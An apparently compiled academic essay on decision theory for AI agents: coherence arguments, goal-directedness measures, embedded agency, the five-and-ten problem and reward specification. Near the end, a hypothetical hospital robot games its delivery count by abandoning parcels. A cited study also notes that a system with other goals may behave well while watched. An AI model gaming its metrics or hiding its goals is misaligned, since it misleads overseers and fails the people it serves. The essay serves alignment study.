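A coherent agent therefore doesn't have to be able to compare every pair of options, and we can state exactly how it should choose without ranking all the options by a single score. But when the agent can't compare two options, the rule permits either. To get a definite answer about the medicine and the samples, someone would have to decide how to weigh gains on one function against gains on the other, and the robot's preferences don't specify that.

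## Does the score have content if any behaviour maximises some utility?

We can give an exact form to Schwarz's observation that no behaviour can by itself violate expected utility maximisation.

Suppose the hospital robot is faulty and only twitches its arm to the left (L) or the right (R). Over three steps it can produce eight histories, where a history is a complete record of what the agent observes and does. The robot twitches L, R, R. We can now define

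u(h) = 1 if h is the history the agent in fact produces, and u(h) = 0 for every other history.

Twitching L, R, R has an expected utility of 1, and each of the other seven sequences has 0. Ranking lotteries over histories by the expected value of u satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If the robot had twitched R, R, L, we would have written down a different function and concluded that the robot maximised its expected value.

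If the robot's observations are partly random, we instead give utility 1 to every history in which the robot does what it would have done after the observations in that history. If the robot's own actions are random, we can give all histories the same utility, and then any behaviour maximises it.

We can describe the victim of a money pump as a utility maximiser in the same way. The coffee drinker who pays $3 to get the original cup back maximises a utility function that ranks exactly that series of trades first.

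### From coherence to goals

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses the trivial utility function to argue that coherent preferences do not imply goal-directedness. A goal-directed system is, roughly, one that consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Shah is replying to some people's argument that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed because they will have coherent preferences. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses his reply into two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. Examples are the twitching robot and a system that always takes whichever option has the label "A".

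This matters because many warnings about AI concern systems that gather resources in pursuit of a goal, which the twitching robot doesn't do. Shah's argument is valid, but it concludes only that the axioms alone don't show that people will build goal-directed systems. He thinks they may well build them.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two replies to Shah. First, Shah's argument is about logical implication, but coherence can help us predict AI systems even if it only makes some behaviour more likely. Second, coherence constrains an agent's behaviour together with its actual preferences and beliefs, so behaviour that looks coherent to an observer may come from conflicting preferences.

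In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original membership offered. Some utility function ranks this sequence first. But if the program really wants the user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, its preference for saving money gives it a reason to change how it decides.

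Grace also imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace expects an agent that resolves such conflicts to end up with something close to its original preferences. If it was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will more likely settle on a price of twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. Few agents would change themselves to want only a particular series of twitches. An agent that resolves its conflicts will also waste less effort working against itself, so it will probably look more goal-directed.

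It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Grace's summary page for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists conditions for it to change an agent without outside help. The agent must detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to make it a priority, treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. Grace points out that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

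In the discussion under Grace's post, she and Shah agreed on a good deal. Shah accepted her explanation of how an agent with weak or conflicting goals might come to pursue them more strongly. He had been objecting to an earlier step, the inference that an intelligent system will have goals at all.

Richard Ngo raised a different problem, that nobody has explained what an agent's internal preferences are. Grace tentatively counts something as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo replied that this again defines preferences by behaviour. I think he is right that this leaves a gap. Behaviour across many circumstances gives us much more evidence than a single history, but we can extend the trivial function to cover it by assigning 1 whenever the agent does what it would do in those circumstances.

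### The poet who meant to be a dentist

In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, the philosopher Adrian Piper makes a similar charge about people. Piper discusses an agent's "coherence set", the ends that the agent has ranked by priority. In one example, Sylvester has to rank being a dentist, being a poet and making lots of money. He decides that being a rich dentist would make him happiest overall, but then finds himself writing poetry, attending readings and publishing a little magazine while neglecting his dental practice.

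A defender of utility maximisation could say that Sylvester's priorities must have changed, so the poetry fits his coherence set after all, or that Sylvester is only going through the motions and isn't really acting. Piper rejects both answers. Publishing a magazine is clearly an action, and Sylvester knows that he is sacrificing his happiness. If we revise the set to fit whatever he does, or deny that anything outside the set is an action, no action can violate the set and it is vacuous.

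Sylvester's case seems easier than the robot's because we know more about him than what he does. He made a decision beforehand, and he is troubled by failing to keep to it. Both facts are evidence about his ends that doesn't come from the poetry.

### What restores the content

One solution is to decide what counts as an outcome before looking at the behaviour. Suppose a shopper chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a quince, and a quince over an apple. If "an apple when a pear was available" is a different outcome from "an apple when a quince was available", there are six outcomes, and the shopper's choices maximise utility if we assign 1 to the three chosen outcomes and 0 to the three rejected ones. If the only outcomes are the three fruits, strict preferences would require u(apple) > u(pear) > u(quince) > u(apple), which is impossible.

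This isn't quite enough, because the shopper might be indifferent between the fruits and pick arbitrarily. We can exclude that possibility by adding a resource the shopper wants, such as money, which AI Impacts uses. Like the coffee drinker, the shopper pays a cent for each of three swaps and ends up with an apple again, three cents poorer. If outcomes are combinations of fruit and money, and utility always increases with money, then no utility function makes this series of trades the best available.

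The assumption about money needs support, since the shopper might enjoy handing over coins. AI Impacts argues that the shopper wants all three fruits and money can buy them, so losing money means losing fruit for nothing.

We can also limit how complex the utility function may be. If the faulty robot twitches for twenty steps, it can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences. For most of them, the trivial function has to list the twitches one by one. Suppose we allow only functions with descriptions of ten binary digits or fewer. There are at most 2,047 such descriptions, and each function makes at most one sequence uniquely best. More than 99.8% of the sequences are therefore not uniquely best under any permitted function. "Always twitch left" might still qualify. But the length of a description depends on the language we use, and an agent's real desires may need a long description.

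None of these restrictions follows from the axioms, so we need some other reason to apply them to a given agent. Training sometimes provides one. If developers reward a system for the money it has at the end of each day, circular trades reduce its reward, and training will tend to remove them even though they maximise some utility function over histories. This is a good reason to expect the system to care about money, but it comes from the system's training, not from a theorem about coherent preferences.

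### Does the score guide the agent?

Even with the outcomes fixed, utilities that fit an agent's choices may play no part in producing them. Suppose one robot stores the utilities 10, 8 and 0 and calculates the expected utility of delivering and of recharging. Another stores only a rule to recharge if the chance that the charge would last is below 80% and otherwise deliver. The two robots make the same choices, apart from the tie at exactly 80%.

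On the "as-if" reading of decision theory, both robots maximise expected utility, because a utility function only summarises an agent's preferences. On a realist reading, utilities measure how strongly the agent actually desires each outcome, and those desires help explain its choices. Only the first robot clearly maximises expected utility in this sense. If we change its stored value for "late" from 8 to 9, it will recharge whenever the chance is below 90%, whereas the second robot has no such value to change.

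The as-if reading is easier to defend because it requires no claims about what goes on inside an agent, but it leaves little use for the score. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms automatically maximises expected utility, and if an agent's preferences violate them, no expected utility function represents those preferences. The score can still help an agent that has formed only some of its preferences. For example, the original robot used its judgement about an 80% gamble to settle a choice about a 70% one. But it settled the choice by keeping its preferences coherent, and the numbers were a convenient way to do this.

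The realist reading gives the score more content, but a representation theorem doesn't establish that reading. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility, then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, although they no longer describe his state of mind.

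Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against the claim that the numbers actually describe real people. Many people will drive across town to buy groceries for $40 instead of $50, but won't make the same trip to buy a computer for $2,285 instead of $2,295. We could explain this by counting the pleasure of a bargain as part of their utility. But if we include every impulse and habit that affects what people do, utility becomes just the "residue of preference" after we factor out belief.

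Weaker versions of the claim also have problems. Expected utility theory may be approximately true of people, but rival theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, predict their choices better. The numbers might describe our minds if our preferences satisfied the axioms, but we have no evidence about people like that, and their minds might work in many ways.

We could instead define an agent's utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. No experiment could then show that the numbers are wrong. But everyone who has utilities in this sense already maximises expected utility, so there is no point in telling them that they ought to.

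Meacham and Weisberg find the same gap in the argument that people ought to maximise expected utility. If our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, the theorem suggests only that we ought to be describable as maximisers. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than to drink the whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. He still meets this requirement if his behaviour matches that of some puritanical maximiser. To criticise him for ignoring what he wants, we must also assume that if a theorem assigns an agent unique probabilities and utilities, these are the agent's actual degrees of belief and desire. Meacham and Weisberg call this assumption Representation Accuracy.

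They would rather defend expected utility the way people defend ethical principles, by weighing its advantages and disadvantages and comparing its verdicts with our intuitions about cases. They would leave psychology to find out what beliefs and desires are. That seems the right division of labour for people. We can check Representation Accuracy for the two robots by reading their programs, and it is true of the first and false of the second. We can't do this so easily with a system that learned its behaviour through training, because nobody wrote its goals down.

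### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to make "this system pursues that goal" a testable claim. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that the field still needs definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for measurement. It needs both because even an agent with a friendly goal can do harm if its beliefs are false. In Levine's example, a drone delivering a pizza sets it down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the destination.

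An early measure comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For a single decision between n actions, their measure is

goal-directedness = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/n).

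The predicted probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × its expected utility), so a higher β means that the agent pursues the goal more reliably. The measure is how much more accurate this prediction is than one that assumes the agent acts at random.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. A random guess has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly.

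The trivial utility function is a problem here too. If utility can depend on the mouse's own movements, any mouse that moves predictably gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting us measure goal-directedness towards other things, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The score then depends on which things we choose, and a low score may only mean that we overlooked the one the agent cares about. They mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative.

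In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measured how much more likely a behaviour is to come from nearly maximising a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing a behaviour at random. In another version, they attached substantial rewards to only some situations, so that an agent would have to plan ahead to reach them.

These measures can mistake a lack of ability for a lack of interest. A mouse with no sense of smell might want cheese very much and still score 0. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea, Shah and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far a system uses the abilities it has.

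Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to look for it as any other, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. They also ask what the goal is, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a measure only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

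The case without cheese doesn't seem like a serious problem, because we can add cheese and watch again. It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. We can swap the cheese for another piece or for other food, but however many tests we run, some descriptions of the goal will differ only in situations we haven't tried.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds such changes into the definition of an agent. Under this definition, part of a system is an agent with a given utility function if it responds rationally by that function however the rest of the system works. Suppose the hospital replaces its charging dock with a much slower one, so that recharging first now makes the medicine a day late. A robot that responds rationally would change its rule for when to recharge, but the robot with the fixed 80% rule would not, so it isn't an agent with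 those utilities.

Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything counts as an agent if we give it a constant utility function, but that this description makes no "non-vacuous predictions". They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of deciding differs between at least two such situations. This excludes a robot that twitches the same way whatever happens, but not one that changes its twitching arbitrarily whenever the hospital changes its docks, because a constant utility function permits that too. So we still have to restrict which utility functions are allowed.

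*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the system as well as at its behaviour. The researchers had a language model move through small grids towards a goal square. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

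Behaviour alone doesn't determine whether the agent slightly wanted the key or was distracted by it. A utility function with a small bonus for keys would explain some of the detours, just as a change in Sylvester's priorities would explain his poetry. Arghal and colleagues also caution against relying on behaviour because a system with other goals might behave well while that is useful to it.

They therefore trained separate programs to read information from the model's internal activity. These programs recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This lets us judge a move by where the agent represents the goal as being, even when the goal is elsewhere.

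## Can a limited agent inside the world compute the score?

An agent can have a clear goal and still be unable to work out which option serves it best. The hospital robot has not faced this problem so far because someone listed its options and outcomes in advance, the sums were short, and it never had to reason about its own program.

### What counts as an option?

If we define an agent's options as the acts it can perform, their scores can leave out risks that the agent can't rule out. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) gives the example of someone who finds a blueberry that, for all they know, could be a poisonous tutsan berry. Eating a blueberry is an act the finder can perform, and the probability of poisoning given that one eats a blueberry is close to zero. The score for that act therefore ignores the chance that the berry is a tutsan berry.

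The robot has the same difficulty if its motor may have burned out. Suppose driving to the dock makes the medicine late (8), trying to drive with a dead motor leaves the robot stranded (0), and calling a porter is worth 7 whether or not the motor works. "I drive to the dock" can be true only if the motor works, so it scores 8 however probable it is that the motor is dead. The score for sending the command to drive falls as that probability rises.

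| Robot's confidence that the motor works | "I drive to the dock" | Send the command to drive | Call a porter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 6.4 | 7 |
| 95% | 8 | 7.6 | 7 |

Suppose the motor has burned out, but the robot is 95% confident that it works. If the robot's options are the acts it can really perform, calling a porter is the only one, and we would have to call the robot irrational for trying anything else. If its options are the acts it believes it can perform, the theory recommends something impossible. If we score the command instead, the robot sends it because 7.6 is more than 7, and it has reasoned correctly even though nothing happens.

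Several philosophers, including James Joyce and Brian Hedden, therefore treat options as decisions or intentions, on the grounds that an agent can decide to move even if it then fails to move. Schwarz doubts that this is enough. An experienced marksman adjusts his aim to the wind by choosing among thousands of slightly different joint positions. The decision to shoot at the target doesn't distinguish between these positions, and the marksman couldn't describe the one he chose. If we listed the exact positions as his options and offered him a prize for deciding on a particular one, we would have to call him irrational for not collecting it. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they are able to decide it.

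Jeffrey also suggested treating an option as a gamble, such as moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. But a robot needs a way to get these probabilities, and they should change if it learns that the floor is slippery.

Schwarz himself proposes giving every available command a tag in the agent's probability function. The tag doesn't describe anything, but the robot learns from experience that it usually moves left after choosing tag X, and less often when the floor is wet. When it chooses X it becomes certain of X, which is harmless because X by itself implies nothing about the floor or the motor. Schwarz points out that AI researchers already represent options in roughly this way.

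Problems remain when, for example, the robot suspects that a safety circuit will shut it down just before it can issue the command to drive. (Schwarz's version has a demon instead of a circuit.) If the robot issues the command, the circuit can't have stopped it, so the probability of a shutdown given the command is zero and the score ignores the danger. Schwarz responds by restricting decision theory to agents that have full control over their decisions.

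Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, tries to define control from the agent's own point of view. Roughly, an agent sees itself as controlling which of several things happens if the probabilities it assigns them rise with how desirable it finds them. The robot would then count delivering or recharging as up to it, but not the weather, because sunshine doesn't become more likely when the robot wants it more. This could let an agent work out its own options, but Herrmann studies ideally rational agents and deliberately leaves aside the limits of real ones.

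### How much has to cohere?

Once the robot has its options, it needs beliefs and desires to score them. The representation theorems require these beliefs and desires to cohere across every decision the robot could face. Kim argues in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* that no human could meet this demand.

Kim starts from an experiment by Fischer and colleagues (1999) in which college students compared job offers. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days of vacation, and job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. Most students preferred B. In a separate task, they named the salary that would make a job with 5 days of vacation as good as job A. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that A is better than B, since B offers 5 days of vacation and pays only $36,500.

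Psychologists have found many such preference reversals, in real betting as well as in laboratories. These reversals suggest, as Shafer also thought, that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. Kim concludes that a theory of rationality can't consist of coherence alone and should also cover how to construct preferences.

Kim rejects the reply that the students are just incoherent and ought to form a single set of preferences for all decisions, because they can't form one. Any outcome might turn up in some decision. Even owning a donkey in a blue hat could be a lottery prize. To be ready for every decision, an agent would have to compare outcomes so detailed that they answer every question it could ask about what might happen to it, and nobody can hold such an outcome in mind. Kim compares the demand to asking people to rank sounds by how much they would startle a dog,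 when the sounds are too high for humans to hear. Requiring the ranking to be transitive is pointless, because people can't make the judgements.

Requiring coherence only about what is relevant doesn't help much. In chess, a large share of the possible continuations may be relevant to the next move. A choice about how to spend the weekend can affect work, health and other people, with further effects after that.

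Kim instead requires coherence within one decision, relative to a goal the agent adopts for it. The goal determines which of the agent's values matter and how to trade them off. For example, an undertrained runner might aim to finish a marathon without lasting injury. Given this goal, the runner should rank finishing in temporary pain above dropping out healthy, and dropping out healthy above finishing with permanent damage, and can ignore everything else.

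This seems too lenient. A person who is offered two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which comes with a guaranteed flogging, could adopt the goal of making money and be indifferent between them. Kim accepts that the indifference fits the goal, but says that choosing the goal is also a decision, and that the person chose badly here. Preference reversals involve a mistake at a still higher level. The students may have answered each question coherently, perhaps by thinking about savings when answering one and travel when answering the other, but they had no coherent strategy for assessing jobs. Reversals clearly disappear in experiments that put people through a money pump.

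Kim's argument is more effective against requiring a complete set of preferences than against Jeffrey's weaker standard, which allows gaps that the agent could fill coherently. An agent can meet Jeffrey's standard without thinking about donkeys. The students fail it because no ranking can put A above B and also B above A. Coherence across decisions can therefore still apply to the judgements an agent has made.

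In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues apply a similar idea to design and suggest building AI tools whose preferences are locally coherent, even if no single utility function represents them.

### When coherent choice takes too long

Even one decision can be too large to compute. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, considers an agent that makes many choices at once, such as an investor picking from hundreds of assets. Thirty choices between two assets can be described on a single page, but they allow more than a billion combinations. Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if an algorithm can carry it out in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length. This standard is generous, since it allows even the hundredth power.

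Suppose a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from any other. Camara proves that if P is not equal to NP, the agent can choose tractably and always maximise expected utility only if its utility function is a sum:

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

An agent with this kind of utility function can make each choice separately. But requiring utility to have this form is a severe restriction. For example, an investor who cares only about total income would have to be neutral about risk, because a curved function of the total isn't a sum of this kind.

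If the assets or goods are not interchangeable, some choices may depend on others, as long as the network of dependencies is sparse enough. For example, whether someone needs sunscreen or a winter coat depends on where they live. They can plan both purchases for each possible location, then choose the location. Camara needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP for this result.

An agent whose utility function doesn't have the required form could still choose coherently by maximising a simpler function, but it might then do very badly by its own standards. Consider an example adapted from Camara's proof. An agent must make 100 choices before someone draws one of 102 numbered tickets. In choice 1, it bets either on ticket 1 or on tickets 101 and 102 together. In choice 2, it bets either on ticket 2 or on tickets 101 and 102 together, and so on. Each winning bet pays one coin, and the agent's utility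 is the square root of its total number of coins.

| Way of choosing | Result | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Make each choice separately | 100 coins with probability 2/102 | 0.20 |
| Always bet on the single ticket | 1 coin with probability 100/102 | 0.98 |
| Go in order, counting earlier bets but ignoring later ones | 1 coin with probability 101/102 | 0.99 |

An agent that considers each choice separately sees only that two tickets are better than one, so it puts all its bets on the same two tickets. The third method, which computer scientists call greedy, takes the last two tickets once and then bets on tickets 2 to 100. With 10,000 choices instead of 100, the first method's expected utility falls to about 0.02.

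Camara proves that for the square root and many other functions, no tractable method that obeys the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result as the number of choices grows. The greedy method always achieves at least half of the best result, but its choices don't maximise the expected value of any continuous utility function, so they violate the axioms. An agent that ran both a coherent method and the greedy one, then took the better result, would never do worse than the coherent method alone, but it would also violate the axioms.

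An agent can approximately maximise its utility without being approximately coherent, and removing its incoherence might leave it much worse off. This weakens the argument that incoherent agents follow dominated strategies, because an agent can't follow a better strategy if it doesn't have time to find it.

One objection is that these results concern only the worst cases. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, imagines a program that finds the best choice within a minute in 99% of problems and takes a year on the rest. We could stop it after a minute and accept a worse choice in the hard cases. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but the axioms don't allow exceptions, so the agent still isn't rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

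The results also don't limit what an agent can do in any one decision, since a program could store the best answer to it. A robot with three options can calculate their expected utilities exactly. The difficulty arises for an agent that has to handle large decisions of every kind.

### The five-and-ten problem

More computing power doesn't help with the next problem and can make it worse. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two agents in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game, and he can hold the whole game in his head and treat it as a function from button presses to results. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, so she is smaller than it, and her own choice is one of the facts in it.

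Standard theories describe agents like Alexei. The best-known formal example is AIXI, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

If Emmy knows her own program, she may know that she won't take a particular action. The probability of an outcome given that action is then 0/0, so the evidential formula gives no score. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) predict their own actions along with the rest of the universe, and they score an action by what they expect to observe given that they take it. These scores are defined only if the agent gives every action a nonzero probability.

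An agent that relies on logical proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its environment, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

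We would expect the agent to take the 10. But let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search can reach.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5 and gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false "if" part counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
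4. These steps rely only on facts about the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can carry them out. It therefore proves that if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. So P has a proof.
6. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof and takes the 5.

The agent has made no logical error, and P is true. Its mistake is to treat P as information about what would happen if it took the 10, when the second half of P is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. Further thought doesn't correct this mistake.

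The agent could look for short proofs first and act on whichever it finds. It then takes the 10, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But this fails in an environment that is harder to predict, because the proofs that correctly value each action get longer, while misleading proofs can stay short.

It isn't clear how much searching is enough for step 6. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, but Levine says it is an open problem how long the proof of P may have to be compared with the proof in step 4.

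Löb's theorem can also help agents. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, each can prove by Löb's theorem that the other cooperates, so both do. One possible repair is to use a logic that avoids the theorem, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes such logics for knowledge and belief. An agent using one would escape step 5, but it would also lose FairBot's reason to cooperate, and it would still need a way to work out what the 10 is worth.

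### Exploration and logical counterfactuals

We could make the agent occasionally choose at random from all its available actions. It would then sometimes take the 10 and see that it got 10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat ordinary rounds as a different situation and ignore what it learned from exploring.

It isn't enough for an agent to be unsure about its own actions. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged agent to do many other harmful things, so it expects going right to be disastrous and always goes left.

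Real exploration can mislead too. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The interviewer can't foresee a theft that the applicant later commits at random, so the applicant may learn that stealing is profitable. But if the applicant were generally willing to steal, the interviewer would notice and not hire them. Exploration shows the results of an action when nobody could have predicted the action, which may differ from its results as a normal choice.

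A more direct repair would be a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would describe what happens if the agent does something its program provably rules out. Functional decision theory also needs such a theory. Ordinary logic can't provide one, because everything follows from a false statement. Someone outside the world can replace the agent with one that takes the 10 and see what it gets, but the agent can't observe how the world depends on its action in this way. Demski and Garrabrant list logical counterfactuals as an open problem.

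### Learning without knowing all of logic

An agent's action follows logically from its program and its inputs, so an agent that is unsure what it will do is partly unsure about mathematics. Standard decision theory doesn't account for this kind of uncertainty. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of choosing between a certain 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. The standard theory only recommends working out the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. It seems sensible to treat 0 and 1 as equally likely and take the 0.6.

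Logical induction is one way to assign such probabilities. It prices mathematical sentences as if they were shares and revises the prices as proofs come in. The only requirement is that no trader using a feasible amount of computation can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory doesn't yet provide useful estimates of how much computation an agent needs for a given task.

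Maximising expected utility with these prices doesn't by itself solve the five-and-ten problem either. Suppose the agent expects nothing from the 10 and never takes it. A bet on what it would get if it took the 10 is never settled, so no trader can profit by correcting the price. Random exploration would fix this, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a rational agent should have to act at random.

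Their alternative is a standard for agents that face one decision after another. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

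Consider a repeated five-and-ten problem, with the bills worth 0.5 and 1. Suppose the agent always takes the 5 and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1" predicts a higher reward in every round, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields the predicted 1, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and from some round onwards its estimate must be 1. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must then take the 10 in almost every round. The agent learns the reward for taking the 10 by testing, so it doesn't need a theory of what would happen if it acted otherwise.

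Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

The standard also covers a problem that no deterministic agent with complete knowledge of logic can solve. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the first option would see that the second was worth 1 and choose that instead, which contradicts what it knew. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to choose the first option.

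These guarantees hold only in the long run. An agent could take the 5 a million times before it learned better and still meet both conditions, so the standard doesn't determine what to do in any particular round. It also doesn't account for how a choice affects later rounds. When two such agents play a game against each other, they may settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee by itself, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

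This standard of rationality constrains an agent's attitudes much less than the representation theorems do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could also require the agent's estimates to cohere with one another, as the prices in logical induction eventually do.

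## How can the score be specified for an artificial agent?

Even an agent with unlimited computing power can only maximise the score it has. Coherence limits the form of that score but does not determine its content, so someone has to supply the content for an artificial agent, either directly or by choosing how the agent will learn it.

Suppose a hospital wants its robot to deliver parcels and scores it on the number of deliveries it logs. The robot can deliver the parcels carefully, or drop them in the nearest corridor and log them as delivered.

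| Way of working | Deliveries logged per hour | Parcels received per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 8 | 8 |
| Abandon parcels | 12 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of logged deliveries will abandon parcels. Its preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and nobody can run a money pump on it. The fault is in the score, so making the robot more coherent wouldn't help.

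The hospital could also count parcels received. If each parcel received is worth w logged deliveries, careful work scores 8 + 8w and abandoning parcels scores 12 + 2w, so the robot works carefully only if w is more than 2/3. The axioms don't determine w. Levine describes the same problem with content recommenders. Designers may want a recommender to benefit its users but score it on how long they stay, and content that leaves people angry or addicted can then score well.

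### Writing a reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each step, and training changes the agent so that it collects more total reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what this claim requires.

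They start from an agent's preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. If these preferences obey the four axioms, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings:

reward for step t after history h = u(h, then t) − u(h)

If the empty history has utility 0, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. In this sense, Sutton's claim holds for any goal that obeys the axioms. But a step's reward may depend on everything that happened before it, so the agent might need a perfect memory to calculate the reward.

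Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), from 0 to 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

(They state the axiom as indifference between two gambles, so it doesn't presuppose utilities.) If B is the empty history, this becomes u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A). The reward for step t is therefore u(t), and γ(t) is a discount on whatever follows. They prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal obeys all five axioms.

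Some simple tasks violate the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Similarly, suppose the hospital robot visits the east ward and then the west ward, and should leave a red box in one and a blue box in the other. A Markov reward for leaving a blue box in the west ward is the same whatever the robot left in the east ward. If that reward is higher than the reward for leaving a red box there, the robot will sometimes leave two blue boxes, and if it is lower, two red ones. If the rewards are equal, the robot has no reason to avoid a matching pair. The task requires the robot's preference about the second box to reverse depending on the first, but under the fifth axiom a shared first step can only shrink a preference or leave it unchanged.

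We can fix this by giving the robot a memory. If its observations in the west ward include the colour of the first box, a Markov reward can express the task. Reward machines provide this memory systematically by tracking which stage of a task the agent has reached. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends them to tasks for which a fixed number of stages isn't enough, such as collecting and delivering any number of parcels.

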